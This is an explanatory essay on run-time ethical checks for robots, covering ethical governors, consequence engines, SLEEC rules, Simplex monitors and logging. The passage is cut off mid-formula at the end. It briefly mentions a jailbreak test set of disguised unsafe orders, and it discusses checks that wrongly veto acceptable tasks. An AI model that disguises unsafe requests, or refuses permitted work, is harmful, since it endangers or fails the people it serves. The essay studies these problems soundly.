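# Run-time ethical checks in robots: vetoes, logs and the problem of certifying them

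## How a robot's action is checked before it is carried out

A run-time check tests a robot's planned action while the robot is operating, either before the action begins or as it unfolds. Engineers add these checks to machines that work near people, from factory arms to humanoids and care robots. Some checks guard against collisions or burns, while others apply social or ethical rules, such as rules about consent or privacy. Run-time checks are one way to deal with situations that the designers did not think of and so did not test before delivery.

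A check issues a veto when it blocks an action or replaces it with another. The fallback is what the robot does after a veto, such as stopping, backing away or asking a person. The log records the sensor readings, the action the robot was about to take and the result of the check.

Suppose a care home resident whose hands shake asks a robot for a cup of hot tea. Fetching tea is a routine job, but much of what matters here is beyond what the robot's sensors measure, such as whether she can hold the cup today, and whether she knows the risk and wants the tea anyway.

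### From camera to motor

Robots turn sensor readings into movement in stages. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a standard arrangement of three layers. The top layer generates goals ("deliver package"), the middle layer converts a goal into tasks ("pick up object"), and the lowest layer converts tasks into motor actions ("move arm up"). When a robot brings a resident tea, the tasks are filling the cup, walking to her chair and offering her the tea. The motor actions are many thousands of small joint movements.

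In newer robots, learned models do much of this work. A robot's policy is the program that turns sensor input into actions. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs movements. Developers often add a slower model to do the planning. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Hansen and Xu describe as a "high-level brain" in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), plans multi-step tasks and hands the movement to a vision-language-action model below.

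These layers run at very different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a humanoid maker's account of its own system, sets out three: a slow layer that reads the scene and sequences behaviours, a middle layer that produces joint targets 200 times a second, and a bottom layer that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Figure gives no rate for the slow layer. For the original Helix, *Leap-VLA* (2026) puts the vision-language model at 7–9 cycles a second, against 200 for the movement policy. (These are design figures. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure released no error rates for Helix 02.)

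Other robots update their plans and commands at different rates. The humanoid in *HALO* (2026) plans its path once, at the start, from a static map. It then issues a motion command every 500 milliseconds and adjusts its body every 20 milliseconds, holding the last command constant in between. In *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026), the policy runs every 20 milliseconds and the motor interface every 2. The two layers in *NebulaVLA* (2026) run at much closer rates, roughly 10 and 20 cycles a second. As a rule of thumb, a plan holds for seconds or longer, a movement command for tens of milliseconds and a motor command for about one millisecond. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels half a metre during a one-second plan step, a centimetre in 20 milliseconds and half a millimetre in one millisecond.

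The fastest control loop leaves little time for a check. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes an arm that accepts commands from an outside computer, and returns measurements, 1,000 times a second. According to the company, the user's program has less than about 300 microseconds of each millisecond to compute. If the program overruns, the controller fills in the missing command by assuming constant acceleration or constant torque, and it stops with an error only after 20 milliseconds without a packet. A slow check inside that loop would therefore leave the arm moving on an extrapolated command.

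*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that many learned policies predict an action chunk, a run of future actions based on a single observation of the scene, and that the robot executes the whole chunk before it processes another image. If the resident reaches for the cup halfway through a chunk, the policy doesn't respond until the robot processes the next image. Li and colleagues see the moment of replanning as a natural point for a safety intervention, but they warn that a correct intervention can arrive too late to matter.

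### Three places for a check

A check can sit on the instruction, on the plan or on each command.

When the robot receives an instruction, the check can use the wording and perhaps a camera image, and it usually has a few seconds to run. It can allow the request, refuse it, narrow it (for example, to tea in a cup with a lid) or ask a question. The robot has not moved yet, so a refusal creates no new physical danger. But a harmless instruction can lead to a dangerous action, and "bring me some tea" does not reveal that the speaker has a tremor. People can also word a dangerous request so that it looks innocent. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a Google DeepMind test set with hundreds of orders that disguise unsafe requests.

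A check made at the planning stage can examine the robot's list of steps and predict the result of each. Nallur describes an experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield gave a small humanoid robot a version of Asimov's three laws. Every few seconds, a "consequence engine", a simulator with a model of the world and of the robot, predicted the result of the planned action. Predicted harm to a human carried the heaviest penalty, and predicted harm to the robot the lightest. If the engine predicted a violation, it interrupted the plan and created new goals, and the robot returned to the old ones afterwards. Nallur considers the scheme fragile because a small error in the penalty code could reverse the robot's priorities.

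An ethical governor is a separate component that tests a robot's planned actions against explicit ethical rules. Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed such systems in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* and noted that most of them only veto or rank the options that the underlying planner offers. If the planner's only option is to hand a resident a full cup of tea, a veto leaves her without tea. Someone or something has to propose an alternative, such as a cup with a lid, and Dennis and Fisher argue that the ethical layer itself will sometimes need to request or suggest one.

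In current commercial systems, the planning model does part of this checking. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether that model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for a human when it is uncertain. The planning model is also the layer with the least precise timing. When Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 on finding exactly when an event happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average, which can be long enough to overfill a cup.

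A check at the command level uses joint positions, speeds, forces and the distance to the nearest obstacle. It can pass a command, scale it down or stop the motion. Franka's rate limiter, for example, changes commands by capping how abruptly the commanded motion or torque can vary. Its purpose is to keep the control loop robust, and Franka Robotics says that the arm's collision monitoring conforms to no safety norm and does not guarantee the user's safety. A safety filter applies a similar idea to hazards, changing each command only as much as needed to keep the robot within its limits. No check on joint angles can determine what a movement means, because handing over scalding tea takes the same movement as handing over cold water.

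In its model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device, a vision-language-action model that runs on the robot, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends combining several layers: a reasoning model for the meaning of a task, low-level controllers for collision-free motion, balance and force, and safety mechanisms in the hardware. The layers overlap. Parada reports that ER 2 can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close, which seems like a job for the command level. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the similar feature in the company's earlier models is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

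The newest release, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out in November 2026 and reviews the robot's reasoning while the robot acts. According to DeepMind's own figures, reported by Infobae, this raised safe completion of tasks by 33% with obstacles nearby and 43% with people nearby. The model runs on cloud servers, which adds delay, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

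Wherever the veto comes from, designers need to think as carefully about the fallback as about the veto itself. Stopping is often safe for an arm bolted to a bench, but cutting power to a walking humanoid would make it fall, because it stays upright only while its bottom layer keeps correcting its balance. A robot that freezes while holding a cup of tea above the resident's lap complies with the check but leaves the resident at risk of a spill. Before the pour, the sensible fallback is to ask, and during the handover it is probably to draw the cup slowly back to the table.

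### Distances and choices

"Keep half a metre away from people" is a physical constraint. The robot can check at every cycle whether the nearest person is at least 0.5 m away. Sensors measure this distance with some error, which engineers can estimate and allow for by widening the margin.

The ethical constraint "Do not override a competent adult's choice" is easy to write as a rule: if the person is an adult, is competent to decide this matter and has made a choice, do not act against it. But all three conditions are facts about a person that neither a depth camera nor a force sensor can measure. Competence is the hardest to establish, since someone may be able to decide about tea but not about surgery.

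*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) points out that rules operate on discrete propositions, while sensors deliver continuous values that can be turned into propositions in many ways. A tremor above some amplitude might become "cannot hold a cup", and whoever picks the amplitude makes a judgement that does not appear in the rule. Abstract terms are harder to handle because a program can hold only a reduced version of them, ideally with one clear interpretation. In one system the paper discusses, a software agent picks the least unethical action under a ranked list of principles, but it depends on outside components to identify which principles are relevant to each action.

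Dennis and Fisher found that the published case studies shared a weakness in how they established the facts. The studies either gathered evidence by very simple means or relied on an oracle, a source that the experimenters assumed was right. Simulation can predict that a robot will bump into someone, but Dennis and Fisher argue that it is not effective for establishing a risk to a person's free will or autonomy.

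They suggest that the robot find out. Their example is a support robot in a smoker's home. People may smoke in their own homes, so the robot might check whether the owner knows the dangers and, if she does, let her smoke from then on.

Nallur describes an early medical program that advises a nurse whose patient has refused an antibiotic that could save his life. The program treats the refusal as less than fully autonomous, because the patient may not foresee the consequences, and recommends that the nurse try again to change his mind. The nurse can ignore this advice. Nobody ever tried the program with real users.

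Both people are refusing something good for their health, but the recommended responses are nearly opposite. The stakes differ, but the stated reason in both cases is whether the person understands what will happen. A robot cannot reliably judge that from a person's face. It can ask her or consult someone who knows her, but either takes seconds or minutes, so the question has to be handled at a much higher level of control than the motor loop.

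The two kinds of constraint overlap. A robot that always keeps half a metre away from people can never hand anyone a cup. Somebody has to decide when it may come closer, how slowly and with whose agreement, and that decision is partly ethical even if the software stores it as a number.

### What a check on the tea would involve

The check would need physical facts such as the temperature of the tea, how full the cup is, whether it has a lid, how firmly the robot grips it, and where people and furniture are along the route. The right sensors can measure all of these. Other facts have to come from records or conversation. These include whether the resident asked for the tea herself or a visitor asked on her behalf, how bad her tremor is that day, and whether a nurse has recorded a limit on hot drinks and the resident knows about it. The check would also need to establish whether she understands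 that she might scald herself and still wants an open cup.

If a robot is asked to bring hot tea to a woman who drinks it every afternoon, a check on the instruction could refuse the request, which would be a poor result for her, or offer a lid or ten minutes' cooling. A check on the plan could replace "place the cup in her hands" with "set the cup on the table beside her", or reroute the robot to avoid a crowded corridor. A check on the commands could slow the arm as her hand approaches and stop it if she grabs at the cup. The decision is harder if she turns down both the lid and the table and asks for the cup as it is. Distance and speed limits still apply, but they don't determine whether the robot should do as she asks.

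A useful record of the decision would contain at least:

- the time, the instruction as the robot received it, and who gave it;
- the sensor readings and care records that the check relied on, with their age;
- the plan, and any alternatives that the planner offered;
- the rule, limit or model that the check applied, its version and its result;
- the outcome (allowed, changed, blocked or referred to a person) and any human reply;
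- the fallback, and the commands that actually reached the motors.

A log that holds only the planner's requests may not show exactly what the robot did, because Franka's controller may filter or extrapolate the commands it receives, so the arm can move slightly differently from what the program asked for. Franka Robotics advises users who are unsure to compare the values they sent with the values the robot returns. The volume of data is also a problem. A two-minute tea run at 1,000 samples a second produces 120,000 sets of readings, alongside perhaps a few dozen decisions about the plan. Franka Robotics also warns that even printing text inside the control loop adds a delay, so a recorder such as an ethical black box, a robot's counterpart to the aircraft flight recorder, has to write its data outside that loop.

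People who work on these checks disagree about what should decide a case like the tea. Some would put explicit ethical rules inside the robot. Others would settle the ethics in advance and leave only a small safety monitor running, which watches quantities such as distance and speed and takes over when a limit is near. A newer group would let an AI model judge the whole situation as it arises. Their opponents would leave moral judgement to people and rely on good records to hold those people accountable. The four views differ on five questions: whether the check finishes in time, how often it errs, what anyone can prove about it, what investigators can establish from its log after an accident, and on what grounds anyone could certify a robot that uses it. The check can err through a false veto, which stops an acceptable action, or a missed hazard, which lets a harmful one through.

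## The case for ethical rules inside the robot

A robot can keep half a metre away from everyone in a care home and still do harm. It can leave a resident's door open while she exercises, read her medical data to a visitor, or wait in the corridor while she lies on the floor. Supporters of explicit ethical rules start from harms like these, which involve no collision. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argue that autonomous robots should not only be safe but also be able to choose actions that prevent harm and justify their choices.

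Designers also cannot foresee every situation. They can describe a factory cell more or less completely, but not a home with visitors and pets. In Robohub's *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges*, the roboticist Alan Winfield proposes that the robot do part of the testing itself by simulating its options as each situation arises. General rules also help with unforeseen situations. "Do not share medical data without consent" applies to a request by phone even if the rule's writers never thought of phones.

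Rules are also easier to understand than a neural network's weights. A nurse or a relative can read a rule, ask why it has no exception for emergencies, and press for a change. Dennis and Fisher argue that people may tolerate a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation, but are less likely to accept a lack of explanation from a system that has violated their privacy. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) add in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* that if the rules are separate from the robot's core program, developers can update them when consent or emergency procedures change, without fully retraining the robot.

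How much of this survives in working software depends on the mechanism.

### Arkin's governor

Dennis and Fisher credit the first implementation to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which published an ethical governor for armed robots in 2009. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine's speed within bounds. Arkin's governor sits between the program that selects the robot's behaviour and the actuators, and every lethal action must pass through it.

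The governor first converts sensor readings, target information and mission data into evidence in the form of true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It rebuilds this evidence for each new action. The design also calls for the perception system to attach a certainty to each classification, and for the people planning the mission to set the minimum certainty beforehand.

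Next, the governor applies its constraints. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, while obligations come only from the rules of engagement. Each constraint includes a logical formula for the machine, a plain description for people, its legal origin and a switch that turns it on or off. The ban on attacking cultural property, for example, has the formula "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark". Changing a constraint that encodes the laws of war requires special two-key permission.

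The governor checks the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if it finds even one violation. If it finds none, it permits the attack only if at least one obligation requires it. A gap in the list of obligations therefore leads to inaction rather than a strike.

An attack that passes both tests must also pass a proportionality test. The governor starts with the most effective weapon, searches the possible release positions, discards any that would violate a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest estimated casualties and damage. It then checks that estimate against a table that sets the tolerable collateral damage for each level of military necessity, from none at level 1 to high at level 5. If the estimate is too high, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

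Arkin's group demonstrated this with a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it had authority to attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported which constraint was responsible. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy itself, and the aircraft had an obligation to engage convoys. The governor approved the strike after finding a weapon release position that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi.

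The taxi result is uncomfortable, but it is a fair example of what supporters mean by auditable. A critic can point to the row of the table that allowed those deaths and argue for a different one. The demonstration used hypothetical values, and it doesn't show whether a real aircraft would have recognised the convoy, the hospital or the taxi. Dennis and Fisher observe that Arkin's group assumed a robot could eventually tell targets apart accurately, and the scenarios supplied that information in advance.

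Withholding permission by default suits a weapon, because a robot that holds its fire doesn't kill anyone. But a care robot that does nothing when a resident falls leaves her on the floor. A later governor by Shim and Arkin, which Dennis and Fisher also describe, adapts the idea to health care and is designed to intervene. It monitors conversations between a caregiver and a patient with Parkinson's disease, which often stiffens the face and hides the patient's expressions. When the governor detects a cue such as a raised voice, it uses rules to select a spoken remark or a gesture.

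### The consequence engine

Winfield's consequence engine rules out actions based on their predicted outcomes instead of a list of forbidden acts. The first version ran on e-pucks, which are small, simple wheeled robots, and the humanoid experiment with Asimov's laws used a later one. Winfield writes on Robohub that the engine runs twice a second and simulates about 30 possible next actions each time, which leaves roughly 17 milliseconds for each. It then blocks the bad ones, and the robot's ordinary controller chooses among the rest.

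Winfield's account of the trials, *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014), introduces the logic with a thought experiment. A robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot can stand still, turn left, go straight on into the hole, or turn right and probably bump into the person. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) gives sample scores for the outcomes: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling in. If the person will walk into the hole unless diverted, the four actions score as follows.

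| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule lets the robot take any action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, the robot must take the action with the least harmful outcome for the person. Here the person's scores differ, so the robot turns right and bumps into her. A plain collision limit would have forbidden the only action that helps her. The robot accepts a score of 4 for itself, and *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) emphasises this ability to compromise its own safety to protect another.

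The e-pucks did not run this two-branch rule directly. Dennis and colleagues explain that the program scored each action with a weighted sum of four things: how near it brought the robot to its goal, whether it put the robot in danger, whether it left a human in danger, and how near it brought the robot to the humans. The robot took the action with the highest score. A big enough gain on one term can outweigh a loss on another, so whether humans come first depends on the numbers used.

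Dennis and colleagues used a strict ranking in their own version, partly so that they could prove properties of the program. The engine keeps only the actions with the lowest total harm to humans. From these it keeps the ones with the lowest harm to the robot, and the controller then picks whichever ends nearest to the goal. This ordering rules out accepting more harm to humans in order to protect the robot or bring it nearer to its goal.

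In the trials, the hole was a marked square on a robot football pitch, and a second e-puck played the human. The experimenters told the ethical robot where the hole was. The "human" robot could not detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it did avoid collisions, so the ethical robot could divert it by getting in its way. With one "human" to save, the ethical robot succeeded every time.

Winfield's team then added a second "human", also heading for the hole, and timed the runs so that the ethical robot would detect both at about the same moment. In 33 runs, which Winfield reports on Robohub, the robot saved one of the two in 16 and both in 3. In the other 14 it saved neither, although it had time to save one. The videos showed that this was due to what Winfield calls dithering. The robot set off towards one "human", detected the other almost at once, turned towards that one, and lost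 the time it needed.

The robot lost both "humans" in 42% of runs without any malfunction. It scored its next possible actions, and none of the four terms in the score rewarded finishing a rescue already under way. Each turn could therefore score best at that moment even though the sequence was about the worst thing the robot could do. A rule such as "stay with the first person you set out to help" might well prevent this, but somebody has to think of it. Winfield's team deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two humans, partly because they wanted a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it.

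Winfield makes modest claims for the result. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he reports the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper's view that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of its actions. That falls well short of choosing the right action all things considered. He adds that the robot follows hard-coded rules for minimising harm and cannot justify its decisions afterwards. In a paper a year later, he and Vanderelst called for robots that can justify their decisions.

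The engine can also choose only among the options it simulates. The e-puck version divided up the arena and tried every possible move, but Dennis and Fisher note that the later humanoid version tested a small sample. The ordinary control program proposed that sample, so some of the ethical selection happened before the ethical layer ran.

### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules state what the robot must do in a given situation and when an exception applies. Calinescu and colleagues describe a process in which a group that includes ethicists, lawyers, developers and users starts from a principle such as autonomy. The group chooses a measurable stand-in for the principle, such as the person's assent, and ties it to something the robot can do, such as recognising a spoken yes or no, before writing the rule.

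The basic form of a rule is "when this event happens and this condition holds, respond within this time, unless that condition holds, in which case do something else". Calinescu and colleagues give an example for a home-care robot: when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for the people who need help most, even though the exception seems respectful. The repaired rule applies the exception only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person replies.

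Either software or a careful reader can find this kind of fault, and fixing it means changing a single line. Finding and fixing the same mistake in a learned policy would probably take much more work.

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use a slightly different syntax. A rule opens with IF and THEN, followed by any number of UNLESS clauses, each with its own obligation after IN WHICH CASE. An optional SCOPE line limits the rule to a setting or a time of day. AFTER delays an obligation. WITHIN sets a deadline, and OTHERWISE gives the fallback if the robot misses it. In this syntax, a rule for the hot tea might read:

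```
SCOPE Serving drinks
RULE T1
IF the resident asks for hot tea
   THEN hand her an open cup
UNLESS her hands are shaking
   IN WHICH CASE hand her a cup with a lid
UNLESS she has refused the lid
   IN WHICH CASE get her decision about the risk WITHIN 2 minutes
   OTHERWISE call a carer
UNLESS a nurse has ruled out hot drinks
   IN WHICH CASE explain why AND offer a cool drink
```

Suppose first that her hands are shaking, she has refused the lid, and no nurse has ruled out hot drinks. The opening condition and the first two exceptions hold. The robot must warn her that she could scald herself, get her decision, and call a carer if she gives none within two minutes. Further short rules would cover her answer.

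Now suppose that her hands are steady, but this morning a nurse ruled out hot drinks because of a mouth injury. The robot still hands her an open cup of hot tea, although most readers would expect the last exception to apply. De Sanctis and colleagues translate each rule into a nested chain in which an exception counts only if every exception above it also holds. If C0 is the opening condition and C1, C2 and C3 are the exceptions in order, the robot carries out obligation i when C0 to Ci are all true and the next condition is false. Steady hands make C1 false, so the evaluation stops before it reaches the nurse's instruction.

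In the language of Calinescu and colleagues, the same list would give her the cool drink, because the outermost exception that holds takes priority whether or not the inner ones hold. In the nested version, whoever writes the rule would have to move the nurse's decision into the opening condition and write a separate rule for it. Reading and debating a rule is much less useful if the readers assume one order of evaluation and the robot uses the other.

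### SLEEC@run.time

Most work on SLEEC rules stops at writing and checking them. SLEEC@run.time, the system that De Sanctis and colleagues published in April 2026, enforces them while the robot is operating. It is a separate layer of software around the robot, and it runs a loop with three parts:

- **The monitor** takes readings from the robot's own perception and turns them into the conditions that the rules use. A room at 26 °C or above, for instance, becomes "too warm".
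- **The enforcer** passes changed conditions to a rule engine, which holds the rules as an abstract state machine (a mathematical model of a program that moves from state to state). The engine evaluates all the rules and returns any obligations that apply.
- **The executor** translates those obligations into tasks and hands them to the robot's behaviour manager, which carries them out ahead of whatever it had planned.

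The layer therefore vetoes actions and also specifies what the robot should do instead, as Dennis and Fisher recommend. Developers can load a revised set of rules while the robot is running. The robot may have to reach a stable point in its current task before it can safely switch to a new one.

The test case is a humanoid robot with nine rules in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. The rules for training sessions cover closing the door for privacy at the start, what to do if the patient then finds the room too warm, rest and encouragement between exercises, and patients who prefer to exercise in silence. Others cover requests for medical data, food between meals, waking someone for lunch, and requests for food outside the diet.

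To check the rules, the team interviewed four experts and revised the set after each interview. One expert contributed to a new rule about patients who complain of tiredness. The experts disagreed about why the robot should withhold data unless it has consent. One saw a legal requirement, and two saw respect for autonomy. They broadly found the rules clear and correct. But all four were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC methods, so the interviews included no nurses or patients.

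For the main experiment, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases by giving random values to the conditions in the rules, then worked out which obligations the rules required in each case. A program on a small wheeled robot fed in the conditions and logged the response, while the enforcement software ran on a workstation connected by Wi-Fi. The system returned the expected obligation in all 750 cases.

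The delay between a simulated condition and the arrival of the obligation averaged 76.1 milliseconds and ranged from 63 to 104. In 99% of cases it was 93 milliseconds or less. The rule engine accounted for 1.68 milliseconds of the average, and most of the rest came from passing messages and updating records. The total delay is short enough for a decision about a plan but far too long for the motor loop.

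The rule engine slows down as the rule set grows. The team built 110 artificial rule sets, with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. The engine's running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses (the fitted exponent was 2.07), so doubling the clauses makes it take a little over four times as long. For about half of the rule sets, the engine stayed under 300 milliseconds. The largest published set that the team used for comparison has 39 rules with about one and a half clauses each, and an artificial set of similar size took about 15 milliseconds. Growth is not a problem at that scale, but it could become one if every resident, ward and visitor adds a few more exceptions.

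The 750 cases tested whether the software follows the rules faithfully, and the result could not have been better. They did not test perception, because the experimenters supplied the conditions, much as Winfield's team told its robot where the hole was. A robot that mistakes a sleeping patient for a stubborn one would apply the wrong exception, even though its software followed the rules correctly. The cases also did not test whether the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the rules themselves.

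The published rules suggest that this gap matters. As printed, the last exception in the rule about starting a session has the robot ask permission to leave the door open only if it has already asked, and do nothing if it has not. This is presumably the reverse of what was intended. It may only be a misprint, and the running model may have it right, but a test that takes its expected answers from the rules would confirm either version.

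The mealtime rule has a subtler problem in the order of its exceptions. By default, the robot reminds a patient who is not ready to eat. The exception for a risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, comes last, after those for patients who are asleep and for those in the dreaming stage of sleep. Because the exceptions are nested, a patient who is awake, not ready and at risk gets a reminder to eat, and the rule does not alert the nurse. In discussing their exercise rule, De Sanctis and colleagues accept that severe physical problems belong in the robot's main program and not in its SLEEC rules. That division is reasonable as long as someone checks that the main program covers those problems.

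The team's definition of ethical behaviour depends on the rules in the same way. The robot is in an "ethics-respectful" state when no rule calls for action, assuming the rule set is complete. The definition needs that assumption because a robot with no rules would otherwise always count as ethics-respectful. The paper lists missing or incomplete rules among the ways a robot can end up behaving unacceptably.

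De Sanctis and colleagues also ran one rule, about rest and encouragement, on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed the next exercise and, when the rule required it, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. This prototype does not yet enforce delays or deadlines. The tea rule relies on the line "WITHIN 2 minutes OTHERWISE call a carer" to protect a resident who does not answer, and that line would have no effect on this robot.

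### Who writes the rules, and for whom

The argument from foresight also raises a problem for built-in rules. If designers cannot foresee every situation, they cannot foresee every exception either, and Calinescu and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say when a set of rules is sufficient. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, add that expectations differ from place to place, sometimes within one region. They cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need nearly 200 ordered rules and a nationwide public consultation to suit one locality.

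Supporters of rules can reasonably reply that an incomplete list still prevents the harms on it, and that Arkin's default shows how a designer can choose in advance what happens when no rule applies. This reply is weaker for a care robot, because doing nothing can be the harmful choice.

Ramanayake and Nallur let the robot break its rules in some cases. In their simulation, a resident tells the robot that she has heard a reminder to take her medicine but then does not take it. A fixed rule requires the robot to report her to a care worker, but it could instead just record the missed dose or remind her again. Their governor scores each option for her wellbeing and her autonomy, then looks up similar cases that an experienced care practitioner has judged. The robot may break the rule if those judgements support doing so and if the break fits its "character", a few settings for how much weight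 it gives to autonomy and wellbeing and how much risk it will take. A care home can tune those settings to its own standards. People can no longer predict what the robot will do by reading its rules, although the log shows which earlier cases influenced its decision.

A learned model can replace the written rules almost entirely. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Given a description of a robot's task, the model estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor then computes a risk score:

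risk = 0.6 × p + 0.2 × (1 − the larger of the two class probabilities) + 0.2 × (the variance of the two probabilities)

If the score reaches a threshold, the robot moves to a safe pose instead of doing the task. The second and third terms are meant to capture uncertainty. With only two classes, though, the score rises whenever p rises, so the governor makes the same decisions as it would with a cut-off on p alone.

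The model let through 419 of 1,285 unacceptable descriptions, about a third, and flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones. Its error on held-out examples also grew during training, which suggests it was memorising its training data. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut tested the governor only on written descriptions of simulated robot-arm tasks. A nurse could read and dispute only the governor's threshold, which doesn't explain why the robot refused to bring the tea.

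## The case for a small safety monitor and ethics settled in advance

Supporters of a small safety monitor want to keep moral reasoning out of the running robot. People settle the ethical questions at design time and express the answers as limits that sensors can measure. For example, a care home might decide that no resident should risk being scalded by tea from a cup she cannot hold. Engineers could then set a maximum temperature for the tea, require a closed lid and limit the arm's speed near people. While the robot is operating, one small component enforces those limits, whatever commands the rest of the software issues.

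Part of the appeal is legal. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) argue that people can be legally accountable for a robot only if it behaves predictably and repeatably. They work at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and decades of building robots convinced them that a robot can be useful without human-like judgement. They think ethics belongs in the definition of the robot's tasks and constraints. They regard the alternative, a robot with its own moral reasoning and even an analogue of guilt, as speculative.

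The other attraction is that a small component is easier to verify. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain that engineers can prove properties of the monitor without analysing the controller it supervises. The proof doesn't get harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when developers retrain the controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor.

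### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture consists of an unverified controller, a verified fallback controller and a switch between them. The unverified controller can be a neural network, complex planning software or a human pilot. The fallback controller does something simple, such as braking. A monitor tracks the robot's state, and the switch transfers control to the fallback when that state nears a limit.

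Deciding when to switch is the hard part. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but stopping in two feet would take braking of roughly 170 times the acceleration of gravity. The monitor therefore has to keep the car within the smaller set of states from which the fallback can still stop it in time. A vehicle at distance d from the limit can go no faster than √(2ad) if the fallback brakes at rate a. With braking of 2 m/s², that is 2 m/s from a metre away and 1 m/s from 25 centimetres.

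One version of the switch predicts the robot's state one control step after the proposed command. If the fallback could still recover from that state, the switch allows the command. Otherwise the fallback takes over. The robot starts in a recoverable state, and each permitted command leads to another, so by induction the robot always stays in a recoverable state. The argument does not depend on how the main controller works.

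F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS also shows how people can settle a value judgement in advance, in this case how much to trust the pilot, and turn it into a number that a computer can check. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The researchers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts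 with less than 1.5 seconds to spare counts as not interfering with an alert pilot.

The proof is only as reliable as the model of the vehicle. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path along a pavement. To test it, they made the main controller steer the wrong way. In a simulation that used the same equations as their safety analysis, looking one control step (50 milliseconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of its path in all 4,000 runs.

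With the one-step check, the real robot strayed by as much as 11.4 m. Checking ten steps ahead mostly worked, though the robot still broke the limit three times when switching between two fallback controllers. Checking fifteen steps (three-quarters of a second) ahead kept it within 0.69 m in every test. The analysis had left out effects such as wheel slip and sensor noise. Jäger and colleagues found the longer look-ahead by trial, in a more realistic simulator and then on the robot, so the margin that kept it on the pavement came from testing rather than the proof.

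### The safety filter

Simplex replaces the whole command, which can be abrupt. A safety filter changes the command only as much as necessary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the standard method. At each control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

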